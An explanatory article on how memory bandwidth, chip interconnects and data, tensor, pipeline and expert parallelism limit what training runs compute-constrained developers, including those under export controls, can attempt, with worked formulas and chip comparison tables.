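# How interconnect and memory limits shape the AI training runs a compute-constrained actor can attempt

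## What besides arithmetic speed limits a training run?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia; Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly from its own memory or over links from other chips, so calculation speed, which people usually use to rank chips, is not the only limit on a training run.

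Interconnect and memory limits most affect compute-constrained actors, meaning developers that cannot get as many chips, or chips as good, as the leading laboratories because of money, supply or export rules. Some of the chips they can get do arithmetic quickly but have deliberately slowed links, because Nvidia designed them to comply with American export limits. Two developers with the same arithmetic speed on paper can therefore differ considerably in what they can train.

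A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. The total FLOP of a training run measures the size of the job, while FLOP/s measures the rate at which hardware does it, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The two combine in a simple sum:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, lasts 29 days at 40% utilisation and 59 days at 20%. Even plain matrix multiplication falls short of the peak. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, gives 80-85% as the usual ceiling for an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites benchmarks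 that reached only 70-75%. In real training, moving data lowers utilisation further.

### One training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, each containing several matrices of weights. Each training step runs a batch of tokens through the model and then makes one small change to the weights.

In the forward pass, the chip works through the layers in order. At each layer it reads the weights and the activations (the numbers that the previous layer produced for each token) from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. It multiplies them and writes the new activations back to memory, where they stay for the backward pass. After the last layer, the chip compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and calculates the error. A chip that holds the whole model doesn't need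 its links to other chips during the forward pass, but chips that share a model have to send one another activations.

The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The chip reads the weights and stored activations again and does roughly two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so the backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of a step's arithmetic. If the model is split across chips, they send error signals back over the links that carried the activations.

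The weight update comes next. Chips that worked on different parts of the batch first average their gradients, which can mean exchanging one number for every weight in the model. Adam, the usual update rule, keeps two running averages per weight, so the chip reads four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three back. With 32-bit numbers, that is 28 bytes of memory traffic for about a dozen FLOP. Blablová and Rahman list these updates among the operations whose speed depends on memory.

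Memory limits a run in two ways. Its capacity, the number of bytes it can hold, determines how many chips a developer needs to fit the weights, activations, gradients and averages. Its bandwidth is the number of bytes a second the chip can read and write. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), so reading the whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. In that time, the chip could do about 24 trillion FLOP at peak speed. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory has widened for years. Across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took more than three years to double (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

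### Arithmetic intensity

How much slow memory delays a calculation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the FLOP done per byte moved. For example, a chip might multiply two tokens, each represented by four numbers, by a four-by-four matrix of weights. Each of the eight numbers in the result takes four multiplications and, by the usual rounding, four additions, for a total of 64 FLOP. The chip reads eight activations and 16 weights and writes eight results, which comes to 64 bytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. The intensity is therefore 1 FLOP per byte.

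An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP in the time it takes to move 3.35 trillion bytes, a ratio of 295 FLOP per byte. The slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course run by Argonne National Laboratory, use the term "machine balance" for this ratio. A calculation with a lower intensity leaves arithmetic units idle. The rule for the best attainable speed is

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

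Computer scientists call this the roofline model, and *Extended Roofline* credits it to Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009). If the toy multiplication had to fetch everything from HBM, it would run at about 0.3% of the H100's peak.

Processing more tokens in each multiplication raises the intensity, because the chip reads the weights once however many tokens it applies them to. For B tokens and a weight matrix of D by F numbers, the intensity at 16 bits is BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF), which is close to B when the matrix is much larger than the batch. With a more realistic matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and 64 tokens, the intensity is 62. On an H100 the arithmetic then takes 2.2 microseconds and the memory traffic 10.3, so memory traffic limits utilisation to about 21%. With 512 tokens the arithmetic takes 17.4 microseconds and the memory traffic 12.5, so arithmetic is the limit and faster memory would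 not help.

How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold for an H100 at 298 tokens per copy of the weights, above which arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth limits the multiplication of large matrices. Training batches are usually much larger than that, and in the book's example each GPU handles about 16,000 tokens at a time. Limited memory bandwidth therefore slows the big multiplications of training less than it slows weight updates, or a finished model that writes text one token at a time.

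These sums assume that the chip can calculate and move data at the same time. If it cannot, the two times add up, and the step takes at most twice as long. Real chips fall between these two cases, partly because different kinds of traffic compete for the same memory. In *StrataCL*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 on 512 Huawei dies and found that Huawei's standard communication software slowed simultaneous arithmetic by 25%. Software that skipped some redundant copying cut the slowdown to 13%.

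### Links between chips

The same reasoning applies to links, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth, and links are far slower than memory. Links come in three levels. A die-to-die link joins separate pieces of silicon, called dies, inside one chip package. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies, and Nvidia has used multiple dies in its leading data-centre GPUs since its Blackwell generation of 2024. A scale-up network joins a limited group of chips over fast links. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips of one server or rack, and Huawei's Unified Bus connects chips spread over 12 racks. A scale-out network joins these groups across a data centre, over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

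The first version of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave data transfer speeds for the Ascend 910C, which later versions left out. Halving those speeds gives the share of each of the chip's two dies. A die can move 1,600 GB/s to and from its memory, but it can send only 270 GB/s to the other die, 196 GB/s into the scale-up network and 25 GB/s into the scale-out network.

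Measured speeds are lower. Hu and colleagues recorded 210 GB/s between the two dies of a package, 170 GB/s to a chip in the same server and 150 GB/s to a chip in another server, with delays of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.1 microseconds respectively. These measurements imply a 12% loss from crossing between servers, whereas Zuo and colleagues had earlier reported a loss of under 3%. Both teams include Huawei staff, and they may have measured different things, but the later figures are safer to use because they include latency and bandwidth for each distance. Even a 12% loss is modest. Huawei's scale-up network spans 384 chips, and only traffic that leaves this group uses the slow scale-out links.

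In the more common eight-GPU server, the steep drop in bandwidth comes much sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that the H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s each way, of which about 160 is achievable, and that its InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s each way, of which they count on 40.

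To stay busy, an H100 must do about 2,200 FLOP for every byte it sends over NVLink, and an H800 about 4,900. The requirement is nearly 20,000 FLOP per byte over a 50 GB/s network card, compared with 295 for memory. *How To Scale Your Model* works through an example in which two chips, each capable of 197 trillion FLOP/s, share one matrix multiplication over a 45 GB/s link. Arithmetic is the bottleneck only if the matrices are more than 8,755 numbers wide along the side that the chips divide between them. Adding tokens to the batch does not help, because the traffic grows with the batch too. Hu and colleagues, citing earlier work, put communication at 30-45% of the time in large-scale language-model training.

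How much a run sends, and over which links, depends on how the developer splits the work, and there are four main ways to do it:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds the whole model, works on different data and averages its updates with the others.
- In tensor parallelism, chips cut up the matrices inside each layer and exchange partial results at every layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results along in sequence.
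- In expert parallelism, the sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token, sit on different chips, and each token travels to the experts chosen for it.

Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Zuo and colleagues observe that ordinary clusters can handle the modest traffic of data and pipeline parallelism, but that tensor and expert parallelism exchange data so often that many developers confine them to a single server.

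### Eight chips compared

Published link speeds are not always comparable, because some count traffic in both directions and others count only one. Nvidia's NVLink figures count both, so the H800's "400 GB/s" is the 200 GB/s each way that DeepSeek works with. Huawei's 392 GB/s for the 910C's scale-up link counts one direction. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C's interconnect bandwidth as 540 GB/s, beside 900 for the H100, but 540 is the two-way speed of the link between the 910C's dies. The figure comparable to the H100's 900 is 784. A chip's total link speed can also be much higher than the speed between any two chips. According to arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), each chip's links in an eight-chip server of Huawei's older 910B add up to 392 GB/s, but no pair of chips can exchange more than 56 GB/s, because the server has no switch to combine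 the links.

The table also gives each chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure used in American export rules. TPP is the chip's peak arithmetic rate in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. All link speeds are in GB/s.

| Chip | TFLOP/s at 16 bits | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Die-to-die, one way | Scale-up, one way (both ways) | Scale-out, one way |
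|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | single die | 300 (600) | varies |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | single die | 200 (400) | varies |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | single die | 450 (900) | varies |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 | single die | 200 (400) | 50 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | single die | 450 (900) | varies |
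| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 | single die | 450 (900) | varies |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 | 270 | 392 (784) | 50 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 | 288 | 19.2 | not listed | 1,500 (3,000) | 225 |

"Varies" means the speed depends on the network card the buyer installs; a 400-gigabit card gives any of these chips 50 GB/s each way. The H800's entry is for DeepSeek's servers. The A800 figures come from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, and Lenovo Press also says the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed. The H20's memory and link speeds are the commonly reported figures. For the 910C, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800 TFLOP/s, slightly above Huawei's own figure of 752. The 910C was Huawei's best chip of 2025; Epoch AI names the Ascend 950 as the flagship for 2026.

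Rubin is Nvidia's current generation, and its figures here are the ones Nvidia now publishes. They are lower than the 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, which drew on announcements from early 2026. Rubin is also the only chip here whose TPP is not based on its 16-bit speed. Its speeds of 17,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits both give a TPP of 140,000, more than twice what its 16-bit speed would give.

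The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory and the same NVLink bandwidth, so its machine balance is 37 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. The H800 keeps all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but has less than half of its NVLink bandwidth.

### Few chips or weak chips

Firms under export controls are the most discussed compute-constrained actors. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand. The rules keep changing. In December 2025 the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved foreign customers in return for a 25% fee. Chinese chips have filled only part of the gap. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Huawei produced 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, compared with about a million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China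 that year.

University groups and start-ups are limited mostly by budget. An American laboratory can legally buy H100s, but a group with 64 of them, at 40% utilisation, would need twelve and a half years for the 10^25 FLOP run described earlier. Budget can also limit states, even when they buy the best hardware. Japan plans a national cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about two-thirds of the 40,000 that NVIDIA specifies for a single 100-megawatt site.

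Having few chips limits a training run differently from having weak chips. The group with 64 H100s can keep each chip as busy as a leading laboratory can, and perhaps busier, since its traffic crosses only a handful of servers. But it has less total FLOP and memory, so it has to train smaller models or wait longer. A firm with 2,048 H800s has the same peak arithmetic speed as a firm with 2,048 H100s, about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but its chips can send one another only 410 TB/s in total over NVLink, compared with 920 TB/s for the H100s. How much of its arithmetic speed the H800 firm can use depends on how it splits the model across its chips.

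A developer can sometimes make up for slower chips by using more of them. About 13,700 H20s would match the arithmetic speed of those 2,048 H100s, and each would have ample memory bandwidth. But the work would span nearly seven times as many chips, so more of its traffic would have to cross the scale-out network, the slowest of the three levels.

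## How much data must chips exchange when a model is split among them?

Each of the four kinds of parallelism sends different data between chips at different times. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives a formula for the traffic each one creates.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas describe a simplified transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The simplified version consists of feed-forward blocks, which do most of the arithmetic in a real transformer. Each block has two weight matrices: the first widens the list of numbers that represents a token, and the second narrows it again. A real transformer layer also has an attention step, in which tokens draw information from one another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph merge attention's weight matrices into the blocks, so each block stands for one layer. They ignore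 attention's comparisons between tokens, which take little computation as long as the text is short relative to the width of the blocks.

The symbols are:

- b, the number of tokens in the batch
- L, the number of blocks
- d_model, the count of numbers that represent a token between blocks (the model's width)
- d_ff, the count of numbers that represent it inside a block (the feed-forward width)
- N_p, the number of weights, which is 2 × L × d_model × d_ff in a dense model
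- N_DP, N_TP, N_PP and N_EP, the number of parts into which data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism divide the work

The formulas count the words that all the chips together receive in one training step. A word is one number, whatever its bit length.

OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288, a feed-forward width of 49,152 and 96 layers. The simplified form of the model has 116 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in the real model, which has separate attention matrices. With a batch of 4 million tokens, one step takes 1.4 × 10^18 multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which is one multiplication plus one addition, or two FLOP. An H100 does about 10^15 MACs a second with 8-bit numbers, so eight H100s at peak speed would need 174 seconds per step, ignoring whether the model fits in their memory.

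### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange nothing during the forward pass, but each copy needs the average of all the gradients before it can update its weights.

Chips compute that average with an all-reduce, an exchange in which each chip starts with its own version of a list and ends with the sum of all the versions. Suppose four chips each hold a list of 4 million gradients. In the first stage, called reduce-scatter, each chip handles a different quarter of the list, receiving the other three chips' values for that quarter and adding them to its own. In the second stage, called all-gather, each chip sends its finished quarter to the other three. Each chip receives 3 million values per stage, or 6 million in total.

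In general, each of N chips receives 2(N − 1)/N words for every number in the list, or close to two in a large group. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that chips cannot reduce this traffic by rearranging their messages. Summing one number across N chips takes at least N − 1 messages before any chip has the full total, and the other N − 1 chips then need one more message each. Network switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve the traffic.

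Applied to all the weights, this gives

data-parallel traffic = 2 × N_p × (N_DP − 1)

The formula does not include batch size, so a copy that processes more tokens does more arithmetic for the same traffic, and the links slow it down less. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* puts the break-even point at the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed. For Google's TPU v5p chip, that is 2,550 tokens per chip if the traffic uses one of the three axes of the chip's network, and 850 if it uses all three. The same rule gives about 2,200 tokens for an H100 over NVLink and about 20,000 over a 50 GB/s network card. When several chips share one copy of the model, the threshold applies to the tokens of the whole copy, because each chip exchanges gradients only for its own share of the weights. A batch of 4 million tokens could then be split among about 200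 copies over 50 GB/s cards before the links limit training speed.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens below the threshold on older hardware, A100s with 25 GB/s of InfiniBand each. The experiment trained a model of GPT-3's size with ZeRO-3, a variant of data parallelism that also divides the weights among the chips and collects them when a layer needs them. ZeRO-3 has the same break-even point as ordinary data parallelism, which is about 6,000 tokens per chip at the roughly 150 TFLOP/s these chips managed in practice. The total batch stayed at 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so adding chips left fewer tokens on each. On 384 chips, each chip had four sequences (8,192 tokens) and ran at 144 TFLOP/s. The speed fell to 88 TFLOP/s with two sequences per chip and 44 with one, both close to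 what the rule predicts. The estimated training time was 74 days on both 768 and 1,536 chips, so doubling the number of chips saved no time.

A developer can't avoid this by enlarging the batch indefinitely. Beyond the critical batch size, more data barely improves each update, so most of the extra arithmetic is wasted. Narayanan and colleagues note that GPT-3 was trained with a batch of 1,536 sequences, so data parallelism alone could use at most 1,536 chips, one per sequence, whereas OpenAI used roughly 10,000.

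An advantage of data parallelism is that a chip can exchange one layer's gradients while it computes those of the preceding layer, so only the weight update has to wait for the exchange.

### Tensor parallelism

In the tensor-parallel layout that Narayanan and colleagues use, eight chips each hold an eighth of a block's first matrix and compute an eighth of the widened list for every token. Each chip also holds the matching eighth of the second matrix, so it can continue without exchanging data. At the end of the block, each chip has only a partial sum of the output, so the eight chips need an all-reduce over d_model numbers per token. The backward pass adds another all-reduce per block.

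Cutting along the feed-forward side alone costs 4 × b × L × d_model × (N_TP − 1) words. With many chips it becomes cheaper to cut the matrices along both sides into roughly square tiles, which gives

tensor-parallel traffic ≈ 8 × b × L × √(d_ff × d_model × N_TP)

This traffic grows in proportion to the batch size, as does the arithmetic, so a larger batch does not reduce the traffic per unit of arithmetic. The traffic also grows with the depth of the model. As the number of chips rises, each chip's arithmetic falls in proportion to N_TP, but its traffic falls only with the square root of N_TP. Using four times as many chips therefore doubles the data each chip sends per unit of arithmetic.

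In the example, eight-way tensor parallelism moves 132 trillion words per step. With 8-bit words, each chip's share of that traffic takes 37 seconds over an H100's NVLink or 330 seconds over a 50 GB/s network card, compared with 174 seconds of arithmetic. Timing is also tighter than in data parallelism, because a chip can't start the next block on a set of tokens until it has the complete output of the last one. How To Scale Your Model marks every tensor-parallel exchange, but no data-parallel exchange, as on the "critical path".

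### Pipeline parallelism

Each group of chips in a pipeline is called a stage. With four stages, the first might hold blocks 1 to 24 and the last blocks 73 to 96. Each token's d_model activations cross every boundary between stages once in the forward pass, and as many error signals cross back. The traffic is

pipeline-parallel traffic = 2 × b × d_model × (N_PP − 1)

The number of blocks in a stage does not affect how much data the chips exchange, because data passing between those blocks stays on the chip. In the example, eight stages exchange 0.7 trillion words, about 190 times less than eight-way tensor parallelism.

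The cost of a pipeline is mostly waiting. If the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be busy at any moment, and eight stages would each sit idle 7/8 of the time. Developers therefore divide the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. Suppose there are N stages and m microbatches, and each stage takes one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage waits N − 1 units for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m units. In the backward pass the order reverses and the first stage does the waiting. All stages have the same amount of work, so all of them are idle for the same share of the time:

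bubble = (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

With eight stages the bubble is 47% for 8 microbatches, 18% for 32 and 10% for 64. (Narayanan and colleagues write it as (N − 1)/m, which compares the idle time with the working time and not with the total, so their figures look larger.)

More microbatches shrink the bubble, but the batch size limits how many there can be. The open model Falcon-180B used a batch of about 4 million tokens, split among 64 copies of the model, each with 8 stages. A copy therefore had about 65,000 tokens, or 32 microbatches of one 2,048-token sequence. Smaller microbatches also lower the arithmetic intensity, since a chip rereads its weights from memory for each one.

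**Interleaving** shrinks the bubble without adding microbatches by giving each stage several separate runs of layers. With 16 layers on four chips, the first chip would hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4, and every microbatch would pass through the pipeline twice. If each stage holds i runs and there are at least as many microbatches as stages, the bubble falls to (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + i × m). The traffic rises to 2 × b × d_model × (i × N_PP − 1).

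With eight stages, eight microbatches and four runs of layers per stage, interleaving cuts the bubble from 47% to 18% and multiplies traffic by about 4.4, though traffic stays far below the tensor-parallel figure. Narayanan and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 10% from interleaving. The gain narrowed as batches grew, partly because the ordinary pipeline's bubble also shrank.

**Zero-bubble schedules.** *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to fill the idle time with work. In the backward pass, a stage computes the gradient with respect to its inputs, which the previous stage is waiting for, and the gradient with respect to its own weights, which no other stage needs. Standard software computes both before it passes anything on. A zero-bubble schedule sends the input gradient at once and puts off computing the weight gradient until the stage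 would otherwise be idle.

If the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take equal time, splitting the backward pass in this way reduces the bubble to a third with no extra memory. With about twice the memory for stored activations, it removes the bubble, provided there are at least 2N − 1 microbatches. Software also usually pauses before each update to check the size of the gradient across all stages. To avoid this pause, Qi and colleagues let the stages update first and check afterwards, rolling back the update in the rare case where the check fails.

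They tested the schedules on up to 32 A100s in four servers. For a model of 28 billion weights on 32 stages with 96 microbatches, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Sequences per GPU per second | Memory used per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 43 |
| Interleaved | 0.82 | 58 |
| Zero-bubble method, standard memory | 0.87 | 44 |
| Zero-bubble method, double activation memory | 0.99 | 74 |

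The formula gives a standard bubble of 24% here, so removing it should raise the speed by about 32%, and the measured gain was 30%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the extra memory as negligible in large clusters, where memory is abundant. That assumption is less safe for a developer with few chips, because 74 GB nearly fills an 80 GB card. *ZeroPP* (2024) combines interleaved stages with postponed weight gradients to avoid tensor parallelism entirely.

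### Expert parallelism

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is an alternative pair of matrices for a block, and a small router picks one or more of them for each token. The token's activations then travel to whichever chip holds the chosen expert. If each token uses one expert per block, the traffic is

expert-parallel traffic = 2 × b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N_EP − 1)/N_EP

The last factor is the chance that the next expert sits on a different chip. It is 7/8 with eight chips and 63/64 with 64, so adding chips hardly changes the total. Traffic grows in proportion to batch, width and depth, as in tensor parallelism, but tensor parallelism also has a factor that rises with the number of chips. In a mixture-of-experts version of the example, with the same width and depth, eight-way expert parallelism moves 8.2 trillion words. Some of this traffic can also serve pipeline parallelism, because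 a token that has to move to another expert and another pipeline stage at the same boundary makes both moves in one transfer.

The formula rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the router spreads tokens evenly, whereas in practice an overloaded expert keeps the others waiting. The second is that each token goes to only one expert. DeepSeek (2024) built V3 to send each token to eight routed experts in a block and then combine their outputs, which can mean up to sixteen trips per block in each pass where the formula counts one. V3 also does little arithmetic per token for its size, since it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so there is less computing time to overlap with the traffic. DeepSeek reports that before any overlapping, computing and sending took about equal time, even though it limited how many servers each token could visit.

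### The four methods compared

The table shows the traffic when each method alone is used to split the example model eight ways. The last column gives the transfer time, assuming the traffic is divided evenly among eight chips with 50 GB/s network cards and 8-bit words. Each chip's arithmetic would take 174 seconds.

| Method | When chips exchange data | Words received per step, all chips | Eight-way split (trillion words) | Sending time per chip (seconds) |
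|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Once per step | 2 × N_p × (N_DP − 1) | 1.6 | 4 |
| Tensor | In every block, both passes | ≈ 8 × b × L × √(d_ff × d_model × N_TP) | 132 | 330 |
| Pipeline | At each stage boundary, both passes | 2 × b × d_model × (i × N_PP − 1) | 0.7 | 2 |
| Expert | Between blocks, both passes | 2 × b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N_EP − 1)/N_EP | 8.2 | 20 |

The tensor figure uses the one-sided cut, which requires less communication than square tiles when there are only eight chips. The data-parallel figure would be two to four times as large with the 16- or 32-bit gradients that developers usually keep. Neither point changes the ranking. MaxText's *Sharding on TPUs*, a guide to an open-source training library, says that such calculations for a single method remain valid when a developer combines several.

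### How small a tile can a chip work on?

The tensor-parallel figures suggest a limit on how finely a developer can split a matrix. If the tiles are too small, a chip finishes its arithmetic before its links deliver the data it needs next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the smallest tile that avoids this delay.

Suppose a chip holds a square tile, d' numbers on each side, from each of a block's two matrices, and processes b' tokens at a time. One multiplication takes d' × d' × b' MACs. There are two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which makes 6 × d'² × b' MACs. The chip also takes part in four all-reduces, each over d' × b' numbers, and receives about two words for each number. That makes 8 × d' × b' words. If C is the chip's speed in MACs a second and B is its link speed in words a second one way, arithmetic and sending take equal time when

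6 × d'² × b' ÷ C = 8 × d' × b' ÷ B

The number of tokens cancels, and the solution is

d' = 4C ÷ 3B

The links limit a chip's speed if its tile is smaller than this, and arithmetic limits it if the tile is larger. At most d_ff × d_model ÷ d'² chips can share a block without waiting for the links, which is the number of tiles of this size in one of the block's matrices.

The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, which is 10^15 MACs a second. Its NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way, so B is 450 billion 8-bit words a second. Mistakenly using the two-way figure of 900 GB/s would halve the tile and quadruple the number of chips. Using 16 bits instead of 8 doesn't change the result for chips whose arithmetic speed doubles at 8 bits, since the number of words a link carries doubles too.

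The table applies the formula to a block with the example's dimensions, 12,288 by 49,152. The last column gives the limit for the one-sided cut, 1 + 1.5 × d_ff × B ÷ C, which is derived from that layout's exact traffic.

| Chip and link | C (trillion MACs/s) | B (billion words/s, one way) | Tile side d' | Chips per block, square tiles | Chips per block, one-sided cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 1,000 | 450 | 3,000 | 69 | 34 |
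| H800, NVLink on paper | 1,000 | 200 | 6,700 | 14 | 15 |
| H800, NVLink as DeepSeek achieved it | 1,000 | 160 | 8,300 | 9 | 12 |
| H20, NVLink | 148 | 450 | 440 | 3,100 | 225 |
| Ascend 910C, Unified Bus, at 16 bits | 376 | 196 | 2,600 | 92 | 39 |
| H100, one 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand port | 1,000 | 50 | 27,000 | fewer than 1 | 4 |

The InfiniBand tile is bigger than the whole matrix, so by the square-tile formula even two H100s could not share a block over their network cards without waiting. The exact sum for the one-sided cut allows four, because the square-tile formula assumes many chips on each side of the cut and so overstates the traffic of small groups. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own figure, 26,400, is for an eight-GPU H100 server treated as one chip with eight network cards.

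The number of chips that can share a block grows with the square of the link speed B. The H800 has 44% of the H100's NVLink speed, so only about a fifth as many H800s can share a block. The H20's slow arithmetic makes its tile very small, so thousands of H20s could share a block if anything connected that many at NVLink speed.

A chip with a large tile can still be a good chip. At 8 bits, Nvidia's current Rubin has a tile of about 7,800, larger than the H800's on paper, because its arithmetic speed has grown faster than its link bandwidth. Only ten Rubins could share the example's block, but those ten would do more arithmetic per second than the 69 H100s.

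Most developers could not use the larger numbers, since NVLink joins only eight GPUs in a standard H100 server. mlkan's *The Biggest Difference Between GPUs vs TPUs* describes how Nvidia raised the group to 72 with its GB200 NVL72 rack, which is about the H100's limit in this example. The H800's slower links lower the limit to 14 chips on paper and 9 at the speed DeepSeek achieved, so in principle eight H800s can still share a layer of this width. But almost no margin remains, and a narrower model would have none.

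### What the tile formula leaves out

That slack matters because the formula assumes that a chip sends and computes at the same time. With eight-way tensor parallelism and no overlap, the chips in the example would spend these shares of their time on arithmetic:

| Chips | Arithmetic (seconds) | Sending (seconds) | Share of time spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 174 | 37 | 83% |
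| Eight H800s at 160 GB/s | 174 | 103 | 63% |
| Eight H20s | 1,175 | 37 | 97% |

The H20s waste the smallest share of their computing capacity, but they are by far the slowest, at nearly seven times the H100s' arithmetic time.

Tensor-parallel exchanges are the hardest to overlap with arithmetic, because the next block needs their result. A chip can avoid waiting by alternating between two sets of tokens, sending the results of one while it multiplies the other, but it then has to keep both sets of activations in memory. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule does something similar with a forward and a backward pass. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, describes how developers can often trade computation, communication and memory against one another, and overlap is an example.

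The formula also ignores latency, the fixed delay before any data arrives. This is safe for current runs because an all-reduce among eight GPUs over NVLink has a latency of about 10 microseconds, while a single matrix multiplication in a large training run usually takes between 1 and 10 milliseconds. Latency would matter only if the multiplications became far smaller.

The simplified model's omission of attention is a bigger gap. The layout that Narayanan and colleagues use needs a separate all-reduce for the attention part of each layer, so including attention doubles the traffic but increases the arithmetic by only half. The ratio of sending time to computing time is then about a third higher than the simplified model predicts, which would use up most of the H800's remaining margin at eight chips.

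### Why large runs combine the methods

Used alone, each method eventually requires a lot of communication or reaches a limit on how many chips it can use. Batch size limits data parallelism, and a pipeline cannot have more stages than the model has layers. Combining the methods requires less traffic than relying on one, because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the traffic is the sum of what each split adds.

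Suppose a developer trains the example model on 512 H100s in eight-GPU servers, and each chip does 2.7 seconds of arithmetic per step. With data parallelism alone, each chip would hold its own copy of the model and need 4.6 seconds to exchange gradients over its 50 GB/s network card, so the cluster would spend much of its time waiting. The developer could instead run eight copies of the model, each split across a pipeline of eight servers with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server. The gradient and pipeline traffic together would then occupy each network card for about 0.09 seconds. The tensor-parallel traffic would still be large, at 0.57 seconds, but all of it would run over NVLink. On H800s it would take 1.6 seconds, which fits within the 2.7 seconds only if most of it overlaps with arithmetic. With 64 microbatches per copy, the pipeline would also lose about 10% of the time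 to its bubble.

The combined arrangement moves slightly more data in total than data parallelism alone, but it is faster because nearly all the data goes over the fast links. This is why developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

Measurements support this. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of about 160 billion weights on 64 A100s with every combination of tensor and pipeline splits. Training was fastest when the tensor split matched the eight GPUs in a server, and poor combinations could halve the speed, even with good links between the servers. Their largest test, a model of a trillion weights on 3,072 A100s, used eight-way tensor parallelism, 64 pipeline stages and six copies of the model, and reached 52% of peak arithmetic speed. Falcon-180B was trained with a similar arrangement on 4,096 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to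 Large-Scale Model Training*.

The best mix of methods depends on cluster size. When a cluster is large enough to use all three, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that total traffic is lowest if the data and pipeline splits grow with the fourth root of the number of chips and the tensor split with its square root. A cluster 16 times larger would have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many chips sharing each layer. In small clusters, traffic is lowest without the method that communicates most, and over a wide range of sizes the plan with the least traffic for a dense model uses no tensor parallelism. This calculation treats all links as equally fast, so it does not account for how much faster tensor parallelism can be inside one server.

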